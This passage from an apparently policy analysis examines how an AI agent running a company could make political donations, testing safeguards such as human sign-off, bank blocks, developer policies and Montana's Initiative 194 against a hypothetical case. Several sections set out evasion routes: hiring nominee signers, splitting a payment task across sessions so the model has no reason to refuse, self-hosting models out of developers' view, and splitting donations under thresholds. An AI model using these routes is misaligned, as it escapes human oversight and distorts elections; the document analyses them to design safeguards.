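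The obvious way to evade the rule is to sign without reading. In 2010 an employee of the mortgage lender GMAC admitted to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking their contents. An AI agent that needed a signature could hide the $500,000 payment among invoices, or hire a nominee to sign. A court could more easily hold a signer responsible if the form showed the candidate's name and the AI agent's reasons on one page.

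This rule would burden political speech, but much less than a ban. In *Citizens United*, the government argued that corporations could still speak through separate political funds, but the Supreme Court thought these funds were too expensive and heavily regulated to be a real alternative. A company that has a human to sign could comply with this rule at almost no cost.

### Controls at payment providers

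Card networks give each merchant a category code, including one for political organisations. Some card issuers, such as Stripe, let a business block whole categories or set a spending limit for each. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, users sign digital "mandates" for their AI agents, which can approve one particular purchase or set conditions for purchases while the user is away. An owner of Harbor Storage could use such controls to let the AI agent buy disk drives but not make political donations.

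They would not stop the $500,000 payment in this example, because a company would normally send it by bank transfer, which has no merchant code. If Harbor Storage paid by card for its own advertisements, the charge would probably appear under advertising. The account's administrator can also change the settings, and at an ownerless company the administrator is the AI agent.

A stronger safeguard would require banks to block payments from business accounts to political committees until an identified human with authority over the account lifted the block. Banks could check recipients against the FEC's public list of committees. This would miss payments to nonprofits, which the list would not include, and payments from self-custodial wallets, which don't involve a bank.

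Banks might not want to decide which donations to block. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that refuse service to customers because of their politics. A bank that wrongly held up a donation in the last week of a campaign would appear to have done that. Applying the same block to every business account would be safer than letting each bank decide which customers look like software.

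Meta and Google provide another safeguard by verifying advertisers' identities before letting them run American election advertisements. An ownerless company would need to find a human with identity documents, but the platforms do not check whether that person chose the candidate.

### AI developers' rules on political use

Developers can see more of an AI agent's activity than banks can. If Harbor Storage rents its model from a developer, the developer's systems process the agent's requests and perhaps its reasons for choosing a candidate. Those systems could block a political payment or alert a human.

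OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. In September 2025, Anthropic began to allow more political content but kept its bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on targeting voters. It is debatable whether a donation by an AI agent counts as campaigning, but a strict ban on campaigning clearly covers harmless uses, such as helping a small campaign with a leaflet.

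Harbor Storage's AI agent could hide the purpose of a payment by splitting the task across sessions. A session given only an account number, an amount and an instruction to pay would have no reason to refuse. The company could also run a downloadable model on its own servers, where the model's developer could not see how it was used.

The developers also have their own interests. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI and Anthropic among the AI industry's political donors, and it would be awkward for developers to decide which customers may spend money on the same elections.

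### Montana's initiative

Companies get their powers from the law, and states have usually given them powers broad enough to cover political spending. Montana's Initiative 194, known as the Montana Plan, withdraws the power to spend on politics. The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that voters approved it by 65% to 34% on November 3, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it.

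The act, whose full text is in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, bars "artificial persons" from spending money, or anything else of value, to support or oppose a candidate, party, political committee or ballot measure in Montana. Artificial persons are entities that owe their existence, legal status or limited liability to the law. Individuals, political committees and genuine news coverage are exempt. The act does not mention AI, but its ban applies regardless of who or what decided on the payment.

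The act covers a company formed elsewhere if it does business or holds property in Montana, and it counts spending on Montana politics as doing business there. Harbor Storage therefore could not avoid the act by forming in Delaware. Its founder also could not authorize political spending in the operating agreement, because the act makes any such provision void.

The act has two main penalties. First, the payment is void from the beginning and creates no enforceable rights, so a television station that had not yet been paid might be unable to sue for its fee. Second, the company forfeits its "charter privileges", which include limited liability. To get them back, it must give up all the money it spent on politics, promise to comply in future, and meet any other conditions the state sets.

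The forfeiture's effect depends on how Harbor Storage is set up. If a passive owner's Montana LLC made the payment and later lost its customers' files, the owner might have to pay the customers personally, which is a strong reason to supervise the AI agent. An ownerless LLC has no member whose house or savings are at risk. A Delaware LLC would keep its limited liability, because the act takes away only privileges that Montana law confers. In the last two cases, the state would depend on the attorney general, who can sue to stop the spending or recover the money.

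The act's exemption for political committees may leave a gap, because an AI agent could run a committee funded by individuals. Montana's election code also treats a company that spends on an election as an incidental committee, a kind of political committee, so a company might claim the exemption simply by spending. A court would probably reject this claim, since accepting it would leave the act with almost no effect.

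### The lawsuits over the Montana Plan

The initiative's backers needed two attempts to reach the ballot. Attorney General Austin Knudsen found their first version, a constitutional amendment, legally insufficient in October 2025, according to the Montana Secretary of State's *Proposed 2026 Ballot Issues*. The Montana Supreme Court also rejected it, because it combined a limit on political spending with changes to companies' other powers. The court explained that a voter might want one and not the other, in a ruling quoted by the Daily Inter Lake (2026).

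Jeff Mangan, who leads the campaign, submitted I-194 in January 2026 as an ordinary statute. Business groups challenged it before the vote, but the Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their case. The court called early review of an initiative's constitutionality "disfavored", according to News From The States.

Opponents filed a federal lawsuit, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include several nonprofits and the Montana Republican Party, which is not a corporation but often benefits from corporations' independent spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The plaintiffs argue that the act bans organisations from speaking and is too vague about what it prohibits.

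Knudsen is a defendant but will not defend the act, which he believes infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it instead (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose white paper helped inspire the initiative, argues that *Citizens United* never required a state to give companies the power to spend on politics. On this view, Montana can withhold that power without silencing an existing speaker.

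The precedents favour the opponents. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court considered the argument that corporations receive special advantages from the state, such as limited liability, and replied that a state may not demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in exchange. In 2012 the Court also struck down Montana's earlier ban on corporate election spending, which dated from 1912. Moore can fairly say that neither ruling involved a law about corporate powers, but such a law has the same effect as a ban on a company that wants to buy an advertisement.

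The act covers any candidate in an election held in Montana, including candidates for Congress, but the federal campaign finance statute overrides state law on federal elections. To apply the act in those elections, supporters would have to persuade a court that it is company law and not campaign finance law.

The act might survive in a narrower form. If a court finds some of its applications invalid, the valid ones stay in force. A judge could therefore exempt companies with human owners and still apply the act to an ownerless one, if the judge decided that such a company has no free speech rights. The plaintiffs in the current case are ordinary organisations, so they have no reason to raise the question of ownerless companies.

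Hawaii passed a similar law in May, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), which takes effect in July 2027. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have each sued. As of November 13, one federal judge had both cases and had not decided whether to block the law (Wing, 2026, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*). Opponents of these laws include labour unions, business groups, Republican politicians and free speech advocates. Hawaii's attorney general, a defendant in both cases, had raised First Amendment concerns herself (Bloomberg Government, *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana*).

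### The safeguards tested on Harbor Storage

The table assumes that every safeguard is compulsory and in force, and that Harbor Storage sends the $500,000 by bank transfer to a super PAC active in a US Senate race in Montana. The three American versions of the company follow the rules and answer truthfully. The AI agent runs on a rented model whose developer bans political payments if the company has an owner, and on the company's own servers if it doesn't.

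| Safeguard | Active human owner | Passive human owner | No owner | Foreign entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and a registry | Detects | Detects | Limits | Misses |
| Extra line on political filings | Detects | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Payment-pattern analysis | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects the foreign transfer only |
| Human sign-off | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses |
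| Default block at American banks | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses |
| AI developers' rules | Limits | Limits | Misses | Misses |
| Montana's act | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses |
| Bank checks and ownership registers | Misses | Misses | Limits, but only at a new bank | Misses |
| Original-source laws | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Responsible-human rule | Limits | Limits | Limits | Misses |

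The foreign entity avoids most of the safeguards because any payment it makes already breaks federal law, so whoever runs it has no reason to obey the other rules. It can run an unregistered AI agent on a server abroad, choose a model whose developer can't monitor its use, pay from a foreign bank, and hire someone to sign the forms or pose as the responsible human. It won't appear in ownership registers if it never registers in an American state. Montana's act formally applies to it, but it has no Montana privileges to forfeit, and its money is abroad. A transfer from a foreign bank should still prompt the super PAC to ask about the source, which could expose a foreign donor but not the software that chose the payment.

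Payment-pattern analysis cannot detect the American versions because each involves only one transfer. A bank might notice that $500,000 is a lot for a storage company, but the amount would not show whether an AI or a human had chosen it. Developers cannot enforce their rules on the ownerless company because they cannot see what happens on its servers.

Bank checks and ownership registers miss both companies with owners because they record who owns and controls a company, not whether software makes its decisions. Original-source laws miss all four versions. Arizona's and Alaska's laws do not apply to federal races, and a federal law on the same model would trace the money only as far as Harbor Storage.

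Some of the entries for the ownerless company are optimistic. Human sign-off, the bank block, the responsible-human rule and the registry would all miss the company if it hired a nominee, unless somebody checked whether the nominee could really refuse a payment.

### Small companies and anonymous speech

These rules could burden small companies more than large ones. The owner of a Montana bakery run as an LLC could no longer have the bakery pay $200 for a newspaper advertisement about a local tax. The owner could still buy the advertisement personally, so the loss is modest. The loss is greater for a nonprofit, because people join one to speak together. Its members could form a political committee instead, but the committee would have to register and file reports.

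Registries and filing rules also threaten anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine against a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. An identifier on every AI agent could expose someone who used AI to write and print a similar leaflet. Courts have accepted much more disclosure for large election payments than for leaflets, which suggests that the rules should exempt spending below a set amount.

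But an AI agent could avoid a minimum by splitting its payments. If the extra line on filings applied only above $10,000, the agent could divide $500,000 into 51 smaller payments to different groups. Applying the minimum to a company's total spending for the year would prevent this within one company, but an agent that controls fifty companies could still split the money among them.

### Where advice ends and direction begins

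It is hard to write a rule about AI-directed spending, because people take advice from AI in many ways. Consider five owners of Harbor Storage:

- One asks a chatbot how each candidate voted on electricity prices, then chooses a candidate.
- One asks the chatbot which candidate to support and follows its answer.
- One picks from three candidates that the AI agent has shortlisted.
- One approves forty payments in a minute without opening the attachments.
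- One tells the agent to support "whoever is best for us" and never asks who that was.

Only the last is clearly AI-directed spending, but the fourth is hardly different. A rule covering any use of AI would reach all five and a great many ordinary donors. The fourth owner's forty clicks would satisfy a rule that required only human review.

Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by basing rules on facts that an investigator can check, such as who approved the payment, when, and what was on the screen. Investigators could then see that the fourth owner spent a second and a half on each payment. They still couldn't tell whether the second owner thought about the chatbot's answer, but human donors aren't asked whether they thought for themselves either.

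Montana's act treats all companies alike, so no one has to determine whether an AI or a human directed the spending. But it also stops human-directed spending, which makes it very vulnerable in court.

### Whether AI direction is the real problem

Campaign Legal Center's September 2026 report on the AI industry attributes the harm to large sums from a few donors, often spent without disclosure, that drown out everyone else. It calls for better disclosure, stricter enforcement of the rule that outside spending be independent, and ultimately an end to unlimited election spending. On this view, it hardly matters whether an executive or a program picked the candidate, because a voter who sees an advertisement from an unknown company has the same problem either way.

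This argument is persuasive about current elections, in which humans directed the industry's spending and even StarkFreedom had a human in charge. Better donor disclosure would also help investigators find an AI-run company, since they need its name before they can ask who runs it.

Disclosure would be less useful against thousands of small donations organised by one AI agent, or against a company with no human behind it whom voters could hold responsible.
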